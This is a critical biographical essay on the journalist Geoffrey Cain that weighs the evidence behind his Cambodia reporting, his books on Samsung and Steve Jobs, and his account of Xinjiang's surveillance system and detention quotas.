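# Geoffrey Cain: correspondent in Asia, author and writer on US-China technology policy

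## Education and reporting from Southeast Asia and the Koreas

Geoffrey Cain is an American journalist and author who reported from Southeast Asia and the Koreas before he turned to Chinese technology and how Washington should respond to it. His books are *Samsung Rising* (2020), a history of the South Korean electronics company; *The Perfect Police State* (2021), on surveillance in Xinjiang, the Uyghur homeland in China's far west; and *Steve Jobs in Exile* (2026). People who follow AI policy read him mainly for his advice to Congress and for the Xinjiang book, which describes police using facial recognition and other AI tools on a whole population. In his written testimony to a Senate committee, *Social Media's Impact on Homeland Security* (2022), he argued that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, answers to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). He cited thirteen years as a journalist in "China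 and East Asia" as his credentials. How strong those credentials are depends on where he spent those years and how he worked.

Cain earned a bachelor's degree at George Washington University in Washington, D.C., which he attended on a music scholarship, and a master's with distinction at the School of Oriental and African Studies in London. He was also a scholar in Vietnam on the US government's Fulbright exchange programme. These details come from a handful of short biographies, including The World's *Geoffrey Cain* (his old GlobalPost profile) and *Geoffery Cain* from TechCongress, the fellowship programme that placed him with congressional staff. Neither profile gives dates for the degrees or the Fulbright.

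### From Phnom Penh to Seoul

The first firm date is July 2007, when Cain arrived in Cambodia as an anthropology researcher. In *Fake News and the Death of Democracy in Cambodia*, a November 2017 article for The Nation, he recalled a country full of state propaganda that also had some of the most open media in the region. Within weeks of his arrival, a group of young bloggers invited him to their conference, the Cambodian Bloggers' Summit, and he came away impressed.

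Cain collected reactions to the news from Cambodia's small blogging scene for Global Voices, a site that rounds up blogs from around the world. Bloggers doubted the tribunal for Khmer Rouge leaders and criticized foreign donors for giving Prime Minister Hun Sen more aid in return for a promise to purge corrupt officials. One post in *Latest posts by Geoffrey Cain*, the site's archive of his work, covers online reaction to a new party led by the activist Kem Sokha. Ten years later, the Cambodian government accused both Cain and Kem Sokha of working with the Americans against it.

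Posts like these record what a few well-connected people thought, and Cain came to believe he had trusted them too much. In the Nation article he wrote that he had made a "grave error" by never asking whether the bloggers' optimism had blinded them. The government proved much better at using social media than the bloggers were. The diplomats and researchers he knew in Cambodia would not have corrected him, since they also expected any threat to democracy to come from somewhere else.

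He soon found regular posts, including one as a correspondent in Cambodia for IRIN, a humanitarian news agency then run by the United Nations, according to the author note in World Politics Review's *Geoffrey Cain*. From about 2008 he wrote for The Economist, which prints no bylines, so his share of its coverage is hard to trace. He lived and worked in Cambodia until 2009, according to *Cambodia accuses American journalist of espionage* (2017), an alert from the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group. That year he settled in South Korea and wrote for Time, and in 2012 he became senior correspondent in Seoul for GlobalPost, an American online service for foreign news. He also worked as a political risk consultant for companies in the region, which is relevant when reading his business reporting.

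The GlobalPost profile lists about sixty of his headlines. Those on Vietnam cover the victims of Agent Orange, the fish sauce trade, schools and the overheating economy. At least two must predate his Seoul post, since one concerns the aftermath of Typhoon Ketsana, which struck in 2009, and another the lunar new year of 2011. The later headlines are mostly about the Koreas. They cover South Korean household debt, plastic surgery and the election of the country's first woman president, and many concern North Korean threats, missiles and closed factories. A correspondent in Seoul has to report most of his North Korean stories from outside the country, using official announcements, people who study satellite images, and the memories of people who fled.

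In 2015 Cain crossed North Korea by train, stopping in Pyongyang and in remote places in the north of the country. State guides choose the stops for foreign visitors and sit in on their conversations, which limits the value of such a trip as evidence. A reporter can describe what he saw but has few ways to check what people told him. The trip gave Cain a basis for comparison when he wrote in The Nation that North Korea and Myanmar were the only other places where he had encountered myth-making about a leader as intense as the cult of Hun Sen.

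### The garment factories

In 2014 Cain published a three-part series for GlobalPost on Cambodia's garment industry. At the start of that year, Cambodian security forces had put down an industry-wide campaign by garment workers for a higher minimum wage. *Crackdown in Cambodia* (2014), by the American labour-monitoring group Worker Rights Consortium, describes killings by the military police, and beatings and detentions by both the military police and an army special forces unit.

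*Cambodia's 'Better Factories' Are Getting A Lot Worse* (Cain, 2014) opens with Sam Ath, a 30-year-old worker who was three months pregnant when she collapsed in a hot, crowded factory on the edge of Phnom Penh. She woke in hospital with no memory of the fall. The headline plays on the name of Better Factories Cambodia, the International Labour Organization's inspection programme. Chhorn Sokha, a labour specialist, told Cain that workers could not bargain for anything better because Cambodia had only a few real unions. Dozens of others neglected their members and colluded with factory owners and local officials, sometimes calling off a demonstration in return for money. Critics also warned that a proposed law would narrow workers' options for collective bargaining. Sokha thought it unlikely that workers could organise freely while corruption continued and international bodies could do little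 more than inspect factory floors.

An article built this way can establish that something happened to a named person and suggest a mechanism, but it cannot show how common either is. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia Garment Workers* partly fills that gap. It describes repeated episodes of fainting on the job, short-term contracts that make workers easier to dismiss, weak government inspection, and aggressive tactics against independent unions, all of which is good support for the background to Sam Ath's story. The claim that unions were bought off is less well supported. "Dozens" is one specialist's estimate, and Cain would have needed documents or somebody who had handled the money to prove a payment to any particular union. He was also reporting on a country he had left five years before, and he credits a second reporter, Narin Sun, with contributing to the piece.

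Cain was a finalist for an award from the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA). The nomination is usually credited to his Cambodian labour reporting, but the dates cast doubt on this. SOPA (2014) announced its finalists on 22 May 2014, and MintPress News, an American site, republished the Sam Ath article on 2 June. An earlier part of the series may have reached the judges in time, or the nomination may have been for other work.

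### The spying accusation

By the summer of 2017 Cain was a freelancer in Seoul, working on a book about Samsung. In July he had dinner in Phnom Penh with Samathida Kem, whose father, Kem Sokha, now led the main opposition party, the Cambodia National Rescue Party (CNRP). Around 24 August the pro-government website Fresh News published an article about Cain, with a photograph of the dinner from his Facebook page. It accused him of leading the movement that brought down the South Korean president, Park Geun-hye, and of now working for a "superpower" to help the CNRP overthrow Hun Sen.

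Cain laughed and decided the story wasn't worth denying. Park had lost power after millions of South Koreans marched against her and parliament impeached her for corruption. But within days Kampuchea Thmey, a large newspaper, had reported the story, and Apsara TV, whose owners were loyal to the ruling party, had broadcast it on the prime-time news. Elizabeth Becker, a former New York Times reporter, told him to stay out of the country. She had toured Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge in 1978, when the regime listed her in its files as a CIA spy and gunmen killed one of her two companions.

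On 28 August the Interior Ministry announced an investigation. Based on reports in the Khmer-language press, CPJ understood it as an inquiry into the accusations against Cain. But the opposition member who sent Cain the news, while he was changing planes in Bangkok, told him that the announcement named nobody and that the opposition was the likely target. The ministry may therefore never have opened a file on him personally, and there is no sign that prosecutors charged him. He still had reason to worry. The International Bar Association's *Journalists in Cambodia face espionage charges* lists one earlier use of the espionage law, against two Thai activists in 2011, and four in 2017.

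Cain denied the whole story. He told CPJ that it was part of a "scattershot" attack on Americans and that he feared detention if he went back. Samathida Kem was a friend he knew from a university in the United States, which explained the dinner.

Just after midnight on 3 September, more than a hundred police raided Kem Sokha's house and took him to a maximum-security prison. The authorities charged him with treason, citing a short video of a speech he had given in Australia in 2013, in which he talked about American advice and how Serbia had removed Slobodan Milošević. A government press unit then broadcast a 22-minute film about a foreign plot that included Cain's photograph as part of a "US Interference Network". Cain flew back to Seoul and then home to Chicago.

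In the Nation article, Cain argues that the state was behind the campaign from the start. A Cambodian friend told him that her contact at the Information Ministry had said officials knew he was no spy but needed an American scapegoat. He also cites reports in The Phnom Penh Post that Hun Sen had ordered a working group of ministries to produce propaganda against the opposition, and that Fresh News seemed to take its orders from the ruling party. The friend's account is third-hand and comes from an unnamed official. The newspaper reports show that the government was able to spread propaganda and habitually did so, but not that it planted this story. The film is better evidence because a government unit made and aired it. It proves that the state took up the accusation, though not that the state started it.

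His larger claim was that autocrats no longer need tanks, because they can invent a conspiracy, spread it on Facebook and so manufacture a mandate. The article's evidence is weakest here. To show that people believed the story, Cain says that hundreds of Cambodians tried to add him on Facebook and wrote to tell him they knew he was a spy, but people who write to an accused man are hardly a sample of the public. By his own account, policemen, judges and tax officials carried out that autumn's crackdown. The Cambodia Daily closed the day after the arrest under a tax bill of $6.3 million, and the Supreme Court dissolved the CNRP in November. CPJ's alert, from before the arrest, already mentions the tax demand and the closure of at least 19 radio stations (Cain's own figure for suspended licences is "nearly a dozen"). The propaganda may have made all this easier to defend, but one man's experience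 of being smeared cannot show whether it made it possible. Cain acknowledges that he was writing as an injured party and a friend of the defendant's daughter, whom he also quotes.

### What became of Kem Sokha

Cain's forecast has proved more accurate than his theory. He wrote in November 2017 that Cambodia had in effect become a one-party state, and the next year the ruling party won every seat in parliament. WOKV's *Cambodian opposition leader Kem Sokha receives royal pardon for treason sentence*, an Associated Press story, presents Kem Sokha's 2017 arrest as the start of a broad crackdown on opponents and independent media. Hun Sen was succeeded as prime minister by his son, Hun Manet, in 2023 and later became president of the Senate.

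Kem Sokha's case took nearly nine years. He sat through 66 hearings, according to The Cambodia Daily's *Hun Sen Pardons Kem Sokha but Keeps Political Shackles, Critics Say* (2026). In March 2023 a Phnom Penh court sentenced him to 27 years for conspiring with a foreign state and barred him from politics for life. An appeal court upheld the verdict on 30 April 2026 and added a five-year ban on leaving the country. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026) called the conviction baseless. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, pointed out in OHCHR's *Conviction and sentencing of Kim Sokha, 33 others in Cambodia* that it concerned a speech from 2013, four years before the arrest. The Associated Press likewise reports that the primary evidence was a video of Kem Sokha discussing advice from American pro-democracy groups. Neither account mentions Cain or the barbecue, which fits Cain's description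 of himself as a prop in the affair.

Hun Sen, acting as head of state while the king was in China for medical treatment, pardoned Kem Sokha from the prison sentence on 25 May 2026. Two months later the king issued a decree lifting only the travel ban, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *King Grants Another Royal Pardon to Mr. Kem Sokha* (2026). Xinhua's *Cambodian King lifts overseas travel ban on former opposition leader* (2026) confirms that the lifetime ban on politics stands. On 16 August Hun Sen received Kem Sokha and his family for three hours and afterwards praised another of Kem Sokha's daughters, Kem Monovithya, as a valuable "human resource for the nation", according to The Star's *Hun Sen welcomes former political rival Kem Sokha into his home* (2026).

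### Thirteen years in "China and East Asia"

Thirteen years before the Senate hearing of September 2022 was 2009, when Cain moved to Seoul, so the thirteen-year figure leaves out his time in Cambodia. The Nation's *Geoffrey Cain*, a note from 2017, puts his time covering Asia at a decade, which goes back to 2007 and includes Cambodia. *Geoffrey Cain*, from his publisher Hachette Book Group, lists twelve years in "Asia and the Middle East".

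None of these biographies lists a post in China. Cain's jobs for Time and GlobalPost were in Seoul, CPJ still placed him there in August 2017, and Carnegie Council's *Korea & the "Republic of Samsung" with Geoffrey Cain* (2018) described him as dividing his time between Seoul and Washington. Only one of the sixty or so GlobalPost headlines mentions China, and that article is about its relations with South Korea. The Senate phrase most likely means that Cain was a correspondent in Korea who made reporting trips to China. There is no public tally of how long the trips lasted. Cain testified that his last trip to Xinjiang was in December 2017, and that police detained him within three days and asked him to leave.

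## Company histories built on interviews: Samsung and Steve Jobs

Cain's years in Seoul led to his first book, *Samsung Rising*, which Crown's Currency imprint published on 17 March 2020. Samsung is the largest chaebol, a big business group controlled by one family. Lee Byung-chul founded it in 1938 as a shop selling vegetables and dried fish. By 2020 it had more than 60 companies and over 310,000 employees, according to WashU Olin Business School's *Book Review* (2020). South Koreans call their country the "Republic of Samsung", and Cain told Michigan Public (2016) that a person there could marry in a Samsung wedding hall and end up in a Samsung morgue.

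Both sources put Samsung at about a fifth of South Korea's GDP. Such figures usually compare a company's total sales with GDP, which counts only the value added inside the country, so they exaggerate the company's share. Even so, a bad year for Samsung is a national problem, which gives politicians a reason to protect the people who run it.

The Lees control Samsung with few shares. In Kyoto Journal's *The Chaebol*, Cain explained that the chairman held less than 5% of Samsung Electronics, the group's most valuable company. The rest of the family's power comes from Samsung companies owning shares in one another, so if the family controls one company, it also controls the votes attached to that company's stake in the next, and so on around the group. Passing this control to an heir was difficult because inheritance tax stood at 50%, or 65% for a controlling stake. Much of *Samsung Rising*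 is about how Lee Kun-hee, the founder's son and chairman from 1987, tried to hand the group to his own son, Lee Jae-yong (also known as Jay Y. Lee).

### The interviews

Cain interviewed more than 400 people for *Samsung Rising*, including current and former employees, politicians, board members and activists. The WashU Olin reviewer, Spencer Burke, says that many of them were anonymous but gives no number. The research took years. In 2010 a Samsung employee told Cain about a leaked video of a company pageant, and by late 2017 he had a manuscript in legal review. The book was due out in 2018 but appeared two years late. In an April 2020 interview with The Verge, *Samsung Rising goes deep on corruption, chaebols, and corporate chaos*, he said that 14 South Korean publishers had turned the book down, some because they thought Samsung was too sensitive a subject. A small press eventually took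 it.

Samsung had given Cain official access for his magazine articles but did not cooperate with the book. His accounts of how much the company obstructed him are hard to reconcile. In *Chaebol*, a published excerpt, he writes that somebody coached his key contacts on what to say and that other sources went quiet. He told The Verge, however, that Samsung had been "pretty good about standing back" while he interviewed people unofficially. Both accounts may be true if the company left his publisher alone but pressured its own staff. Readers cannot tell which interviews the coaching affected.

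Access also shaped what the book covers. Cain interviewed only one member of the Lee family, while former American executives were easier to reach and freer to talk. A New York Times reviewer complained in *Samsung* (2020) that the Lees stay distant and that American smartphone marketing gets more space than most readers could want.

### Discipline, fires and Apple

Cain describes Samsung as a company run like an army and devoted to its chairman, Lee Kun-hee. In June 1993 Lee gathered his executives at a hotel near Frankfurt and lectured them for three days about shoddy products, telling them to "change everything except your wife and children". Two years later he had workers at a handset factory smash and burn $50 million worth of faulty phones and other devices. Samsung has never released a full transcript of the Frankfurt speeches, so Cain pieced them together from eyewitnesses, videos,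 press reports and company publications. These are good sources for what Lee said and how his audience felt. But Cain also writes that the strategy worked, and people's memories of crying at the bonfire are not enough to show that. Samsung's phones improved afterwards, but they might also have improved under a quieter chairman with the same engineers.

Tony Michell, who had written his own book about Samsung Electronics, made a similar complaint in his review of *Samsung Rising* for Asian Review of Books. He doubted that readers would understand how Samsung succeeded so well between its blunders. Cain's book has little on semiconductors, where most of the profit comes from, and mentions Yun Jong-yong, who led Samsung Electronics from 1999 to 2007, only four times. Michell is a rival author, but readers can check these omissions for themselves.

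Samsung objected most to Cain's comparison with North Korea. In the leaked video, new recruits in a stadium hold up coloured cards to form pictures of phones and sales targets, and several employees told him it reminded them of Pyongyang's mass games. A Samsung public relations executive called the comparison offensive and asked him to compare the company with Apple or IBM. Then, in December 2017, the South Korean newspaper Hankyoreh published an interview in which Cain recalled seeing words in praise of the chairman all over a Samsung office in 2009. According to UPI (2017), Samsung's communications office replied that no such office existed, then or now, and that none of its countless visitors had ever seen one.

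The account of the office walls rests on one man's memory, and Samsung disputes it. The pageant is better documented, but it is weaker evidence than Cain suggests, because a recruit who dislikes the card display can resign. Samsung cancelled the event in 2016 during a campaign to behave more like a start-up. A marketer told Cain that staff came to work in shorts that summer and that the old clothing rules were back by autumn.

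Galaxy Note 7 phones began catching fire the same year. Samsung recalled them, sent out replacements that also caught fire, and then scrapped the model. Cain blames a management that gave orders as if in battle, with executives who refused to believe there was a problem and told employees not to discuss it. In Cult of Mac's *Samsung Rising charts company's ruthless quest to 'beat Apple'*, he says that during the crisis the press office emailed a news outlet to call his commentary "inappropriate". Samsung was soon making record profits, thanks to chips and displays it had invested in decades earlier, but Cain maintains that it never fixed the underlying culture.

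Cain's account of the rivalry with Apple has the best evidence. Samsung supplied Apple with memory chips, and Apple sued it in 2011 for copying the iPhone. Todd Pendleton, a former Nike marketer working for Samsung in Texas, responded with advertisements that mocked people queuing outside Apple stores. The lawsuits forced Apple to hand over internal emails and presentations, which show its marketers panicking over the advertisements. Pendleton's colleagues also all described him to Cain as brilliant, though that might just be loyalty. Cain claims only that the campaign made the contest look like Coke against Pepsi, not that it beat Apple.

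Most reviewers enjoyed the book, and the Financial Times and McKinsey longlisted it for their 2020 business book award. In an extract on Book Marks, the Financial Times reviewer called the book gripping but wondered why an author with 400 interviews and leaked documents quoted so much from newspapers and broadcasters. Asia Times admired Cain's sources but found it irritating that he kept reporting what he ate and drank with them. It also noted that the book has only one line on Huawei, Samsung's Chinese competitor.

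### The e-Samsung affair

Cain's account of e-Samsung shows how he gets from his sources to a judgment. In 2000 Lee Jae-yong, then in his early thirties, became the main shareholder of e-Samsung, a group of more than a dozen internet ventures. The dot-com crash ruined the group, which lost $20.4 million. Nine Samsung companies then bought the failing shares, which spared Lee much of the damage. The Fair Trade Commission, South Korea's competition regulator, investigated and found no wrongdoing.

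Cain relies here on *Thinking of Samsung*, a memoir by Kim Yong-chul, a former top lawyer at the group. Kim writes that e-Samsung was meant to be the "crown prince's sensational debut" and that Lee skipped many of its meetings. He also writes that the regulator found nothing because he had sent two lawyers to destroy the relevant documents. Kim had put about $17,000 of his own money into the venture and later became a whistleblower against Samsung, so he had reasons to describe events unfavorably. But people seldom invent a confession to destroying evidence. Cain adds that the regulator fined Samsung companies six times for obstructing its investigators. Those fines make Kim's story more plausible, though they don't establish what was in the files he says he had destroyed.

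The rescue is therefore fairly well established, and it supports Cain's view that the family protected its heir from failure. His doubts about Lee's ability have weaker support. In the excerpt, minority shareholders complain that Lee was "more entitled than he was competent". The New York Times review later said he was "widely regarded" that way. Many able people lost money on the internet in 2000, and if Lee hardly came to meetings, the collapse is better evidence about his diligence than about his judgment. Cain told The Verge that e-Samsung was the only business Lee had actually led. Shareholders therefore have good reason to want to know more about him, but one business is a poor basis for judging his ability.

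### Was South Korea lenient to Lee Jae-yong?

In 2015 two Samsung companies, Samsung C&T and Cheil Industries, merged on terms that strengthened Lee's control of the group. The American hedge fund Elliott Management, a shareholder in C&T, fought the deal, but South Korea's national pension fund voted for it. Prosecutors later accused Lee of having bribed President Park Geun-hye to secure government support, partly by paying for the riding career of her friend's daughter. The scandal broke in 2016 and led to Park's removal from office. In August 2017 a court sentenced Lee to five years in prison for bribery, embezzlement and perjury.

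Lee served about one year in prison. In February 2018 an appeal court upheld his bribery conviction but cut the amount from $6.4 million to $3.3 million, accepted that Park had threatened Samsung, and reduced his sentence to two and a half years, suspended. That September Lee accompanied the next president, Moon Jae-in, to a summit in North Korea. Cain saw an old pattern in the case, writing that more than half the family heads of the ten largest chaebol have criminal convictions and that presidents have pardoned all of those convicted. In April 2020, with a retrial pending, he predicted that the courts would be lenient with Lee, though he acknowledged that Lee might return to prison.

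Lee returned to prison in January 2021, when the Seoul High Court sentenced him to two and a half years without suspension. In a February 2022 interview, *Geoffrey Cain on "Samsung Rising"* (Miller, 2022), Cain conceded that this time a business leader "got a real prison sentence". But the government had paroled Lee in August 2021, after seven months, and President Yoon Suk-yeol pardoned him in August 2022. Lee's sentence had already ended by then, so the pardon lifted a five-year restriction on his employment. The government said it wanted business leaders to help revive the economy, almost exactly the reasoning Cain had described two years earlier.

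In all, Lee spent about a year and a half in prison. Cain lists other chaebol convictions but doesn't compare them with the sentences South Korean courts give ordinary people who pay bribes on this scale, so his list doesn't show whether Lee's punishment was lenient. The parole and the pardon support Cain's argument better than the length of the sentence does, because ministers openly cited Lee's importance to the economy, which would not help an ordinary prisoner.

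The merger led to a separate trial for stock manipulation and accounting fraud. Burke had written in 2020 of "obvious breaches of fiduciary duty and fraud". The Seoul Central District Court disagreed and acquitted Lee of every charge in February 2024. The High Court upheld the acquittal a year later, and the Supreme Court made it final in July 2025. These rulings do not belong on Cain's list, because a pardon spares someone a court has found guilty, whereas here three courts held that prosecutors had not proved their case. The bribery conviction still stands, which is consistent with the acquittal because a businessman can pay a president to help along a merger that is itself legal.

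### Steve Jobs in Exile

Portfolio published Cain's third book, *Steve Jobs in Exile*, in May 2026. It covers the twelve years between Jobs's removal from Apple in 1985 and his return, most of which he spent building NeXT, a computer company he started with five Apple employees. Its machines were admired, but few sold. By early 1993 Jobs had closed the hardware division and laid off more than half the staff, as Cain recounts in *Three days in*. Jobs was also spending his fortune on Pixar, the animation company. Apple eventually bought NeXT, brought Jobs back, and built the modern Mac's operating system on NeXT's software.

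In *The Other Steve Jobs, in the Wilderness*, Cain argues that these were the hardest and most formative years of Jobs's life, and compares them to the long periods of failure in the careers of Lincoln and Churchill. The technical part of his argument is secure, because the software can be traced from one company to the other. The claim that failure taught Jobs how to lead is harder to test. Everyone Cain interviewed knew that Jobs later succeeded with the iPhone, and people who know about a later success tend to find lessons in the failures before it. Many other founders fail for a decade and never recover, but writers rarely cover them.

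Reviewers mostly accepted the thesis. Snell (2026), in *'Steve Jobs in Exile' recounts Apple founder's tough mid-career lessons*, read Jobs's failures as preparation for running Apple. Cult of Mac's *Steve Jobs in Exile is the essential telling of Jobs' NeXT years* gave the book five stars. Clegg (2026) thought it fascinating but sometimes too detailed. Rose (2026), in *Steve Jobs in Exile*, disputed the subtitle's claim that this is an "untold story". Harris (2026), in *STEVE JOBS IN EXILE by Geoffrey Cain*, pointed out that Alan Deutschman had covered the same period in *The Second Coming of Steve Jobs* in 2000.

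Cain added source material to the story of Jobs's NeXT years. Particle.news' *New Book Recasts Steve Jobs's NeXT Years as a Long, Humbling Education* puts the number of interviewees at 111, barely a quarter of the Samsung total, but they gave him far more to check their memories against. Some had kept letters, memos and tapes in their closets for decades. Because NeXT no longer existed, nobody could lose a job by talking. An archivist at Carnegie Mellon University told Cain that he was the first person in about fifteen years to open the NeXT archive there.

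Samsung employees could tell Cain what their bosses said and what they were afraid of, but few had been present when the family made its decisions. In 2020 someone familiar with Lee Kun-hee's medical care told Cain that the chairman, unseen since a heart attack in 2014, was "on ice". Cain could not confirm this and left it out of the book. Even prosecutors with search warrants struggled to show what the family intended. They seized Samsung's computer files for the merger trial, but the courts threw out some of them because investigators had collected them unlawfully.

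## The Perfect Police State and the testimony of Uyghur exiles

Cain wrote about Samsung while living in Seoul, but he had to write his next book, *The Perfect Police State* (PublicAffairs, June 2021), mostly from outside Xinjiang, the region it describes. The authorities there have sent huge numbers of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims to re-education camps without trial. Cain argues that police selected many of them using software that was meant to predict crime but did so very poorly.

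Cain never went back to Xinjiang after police detained him in December 2017, although the book's subtitle calls it an "undercover odyssey". In a WGLT radio interview, *'The Perfect Police State' Paints A Picture Of The Surveillance China Uses*, he says he reported mainly through refugees and spent three years in Turkey, where many of them live. In *Techno-Authoritarianism*, his written testimony to a congressional commission on China, Cain (2021) says he interviewed 168 people. He calls them all Uyghur and Kazakh refugees, but his own list includes American and European diplomats, academics and Chinese officials, so he must have interviewed fewer than 168 exiles, and he doesn't say how many.

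According to the historian Eric Schluessel's *A Review of "The Perfect Police State" by Geoffrey Cain*, most of the interviewees came to Cain through the Uyghur activist Abduweli Ayup. An activist's contacts are likely to be people who have suffered and want to talk about it. A Middle East Quarterly review, *The Perfect Police State* (2022), quotes Cain as writing that every Uyghur he interviewed had at least two relatives and three friends who had disappeared. That describes a group of exiles and cannot be used to work out how many families in Xinjiang lost someone. How Cain found his witnesses matters less when they describe what a camp was like or how a control room worked.

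Cain spent three months checking the book with a professional fact-checker and another journalist. They compared the exiles' accounts with those other refugees had published and looked for the camps on satellite images. Such checks can reveal that a witness has placed a building in the wrong town, but they are less useful for confirming what happened inside it, because someone who had read the earlier accounts could pass them as easily as someone who had lived through the events.

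### Three witnesses

The central figure is "Maysem", a pseudonym for a young woman from a well-connected family in Kashgar who was studying for a master's degree in Ankara. Cain told her story at a bookshop event, broadcast as WETA's *The Perfect Police State*. When she came home in the summer of 2016, an official told her that her studies in Turkey and her heavy reading were suspicious, and police put a camera in the family's living room. Every weekend, three officers asked her questions such as why she had used the back door. In September officials took her to a re-education centre and, within hours, to a harsher detention centre. She had to praise the party and deny the evidence of her senses. Her mother helped get her out after about a week, and she escaped to Turkey before the authorities began seizing passports.

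"Irfan", also a pseudonym, joined a telecoms company in Urumqi, the regional capital, in 2007 and managed teams that installed cameras for the police. At first he thought he was helping to fight crime. His Han Chinese colleagues gradually shut him out, and in 2015 he lost his post and went to work for a television station, broadcasting videos about how happy Uyghurs were.

The third witness, Yusupjan Ahmet, let Cain use his name because he had already gone public. He said China's Ministry of State Security had tortured his mother to make him spy on other Uyghurs, first among militants in Afghanistan and then in Istanbul. His handlers told him a terrorist group had infiltrated the Uyghurs in Turkey, but he found no sign of it. In November 2020, as he was preparing to talk to the BBC, a gunman shot him twice in the shoulder. Cain told the bookshop audience that the man was probably a hired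 assassin, perhaps working for Chinese intelligence, but offered no evidence of who had hired him. Two Uyghurs in the Turkish town where Ahmet had hidden told Cain they knew little about him, so Ahmet himself is the main source for the story of his spying.

Irfan lost his access to the police network in 2015 and Maysem left Xinjiang in 2016. The mass internments began in the spring of 2017, so neither saw the camps or the software at full scale. Maysem's week in detention was short by later standards. *Wash Brains, Cleanse Hearts* (Zenz, 2019), a study of Chinese government files, describes a secret directive of November 2017 that required detainees to stay at least a year. Cain talked to other former detainees and technology workers, but for the worst period he needed other people's documents and reporting.

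Tom Miller (2021), in *President Xi's panopticon*, complained that Cain's book leans heavily on the work of a few correspondents and researchers. One example of that work is *This Is What A 21st-Century Police State Really Looks Like* (Rajagopalan, 2017), a report from Kashgar two months before Cain's last visit, which described checkpoints where police searched phones for banned apps. Miller still thought Cain had done something useful by bringing this work together, and he especially liked the account of how Xinjiang became a laboratory for surveillance.

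Miller was harsher about Cain's knowledge of China. Cain writes that the country "completed its project of national revival" in 2020, but the target is 2049. He may have been thinking of the party's goal of a "moderately prosperous society", which was due around 2020. The mistake hardly affects the chapters on Xinjiang. Miller also mocked the scenes in which police stop Uyghurs on the way to the grocery store or for buying a six-pack of beer, which he thought sounded like the American Midwest.

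Those scenes come from the prologue, which describes one day in the life of a Uyghur woman who wakes beside a government minder, takes a compulsory birth control pill at noon and watches the news in front of a police camera. Cain presents this as an ordinary day, but police put a camera in Maysem's living room because they suspected her, which suggests that most homes did not have one. A bigger problem than the prologue's vocabulary is that it combines abuses that happened to different people into a single day, so readers cannot tell which were common and which were rare.

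Other reviewers had fewer doubts. Publishers Weekly's *The Perfect Police State* (2021) called the book "impassioned and well-informed", and Kirkus Reviews' *The Perfect Police State* gave it a starred review. The book also earned a Citation for Excellence in the Cornelius Ryan Award competition, which honors books on international affairs. The award went to a book on Nigeria's kidnapped schoolgirls, according to the Overseas Press Club's *The Cornelius Ryan Award 2021*.

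### From the camera to the camp

After ethnic riots killed nearly 200 people in Urumqi in July 2009, police began replacing old closed-circuit cameras with digital ones connected to control rooms. Irfan's team chose the street corners and ran the cables. Face-recognition software could identify people on screen only if it had good records to match them against, and the government had few. In *The Rise of China's State Surveillance Machinery*, an excerpt from the book, Irfan says the missing data came from companies. From April 2013 his office collected records of who was messaging whom on WeChat, China's main messaging app. In 2015 it began scanning the messages themselves for words like "Koran".

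The authorities also collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65, and voice samples from people applying for passports, as Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes. Neighbourhood officials reported changes in people's habits. Other officials stayed in Muslim families' homes and entered what they learned into apps.

Around 2016 police began pooling all this in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). It attaches each record to a person's national identity number, so a camera sighting, a petrol purchase and a neighbour's complaint can end up in the same file. If something looks wrong, the IJOP sends an alert, which Cain's sources called a "nudge", to an officer's phone. The officer visits the person, questions him, may search his phone, and reports whether he seems suspicious. Officials can then leave him alone,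 restrict where he goes or send him to a camp.

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the police app in early 2018 and hired a Berlin security firm to reverse-engineer it. The app prompts officers to look into people who avoid their front door, use too much electricity or stay abroad too long. It lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and 36 types of people as needing special attention. This strongly supports Cain's account of what the police were looking for, because it comes from their own software.

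Human Rights Watch's research gives less support to Cain's account of how the software flags people. Cain testified that the IJOP used a crude algorithm that learned from data, found correlations and flagged people for reasons its users often couldn't understand. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system seems to follow simple rules. For example, an officer must investigate if the person driving a car is not its registered owner. People have to write such rules, so officials, rather than an algorithm, decided that using the back door was suspicious. The researchers couldn't see inside the central system, so more complicated software may be running there. But Cain's description fits Irfan's WeChat scanner better, and Irfan lost his post before the IJOP was running.

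Cain has also been careless about this in interviews. In Roughol's podcast *How China perfected the police state*, he said that buying diapers raises a person's trust ranking with the government in Xinjiang and that playing too many video games lowers it. In his book, an executive at Sesame Credit, a commercial credit-scoring service, gives those examples to explain how the service might judge its customers.

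### Quotas and bad data

Cain's most important finding is that the IJOP failed at its intended task. Neighbourhood monitors supplied much of its information under vague orders from ambitious officials, who demanded a set number of potential terrorists. The software processed these reports and returned lists of innocent people. Schluessel summed this up with the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out" and wrote that the IJOP gave the authorities only an illusion of control.

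Later evidence strongly supports Cain here. The Associated Press investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) drew on leaked emails, a copy of software used in the IJOP and interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers from Xinjiang. In one week of 2017, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, most of whom were detained. Engineers rushed to fix a bug so that hundreds of people wrongly rated high-risk could go free. Six former officers and administrators described arrest quotas. Administrators often scored people out of 100, deducting points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur.

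The quotas complicate Cain's emphasis on technology. If officials had to detain a certain number of people, better software would have changed which people they took but not how many. The cameras and databases made it much easier to find and track people. But the decision to lock up a large part of the population was political, and local officials could have filled a quota from a handwritten list.

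The phrase "illusion of control" is also too strong. Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher, told Kang that attendance at her housing compound's compulsory flag-raising fell from 400 to just over 100 as police arrested her neighbours. A system that does this has control, even if it can't predict any crimes. Cain made a similar point at the bookshop when he called the police state "perfect because of its imperfections". People who can't tell what will get them arrested become afraid to do anything unusual.

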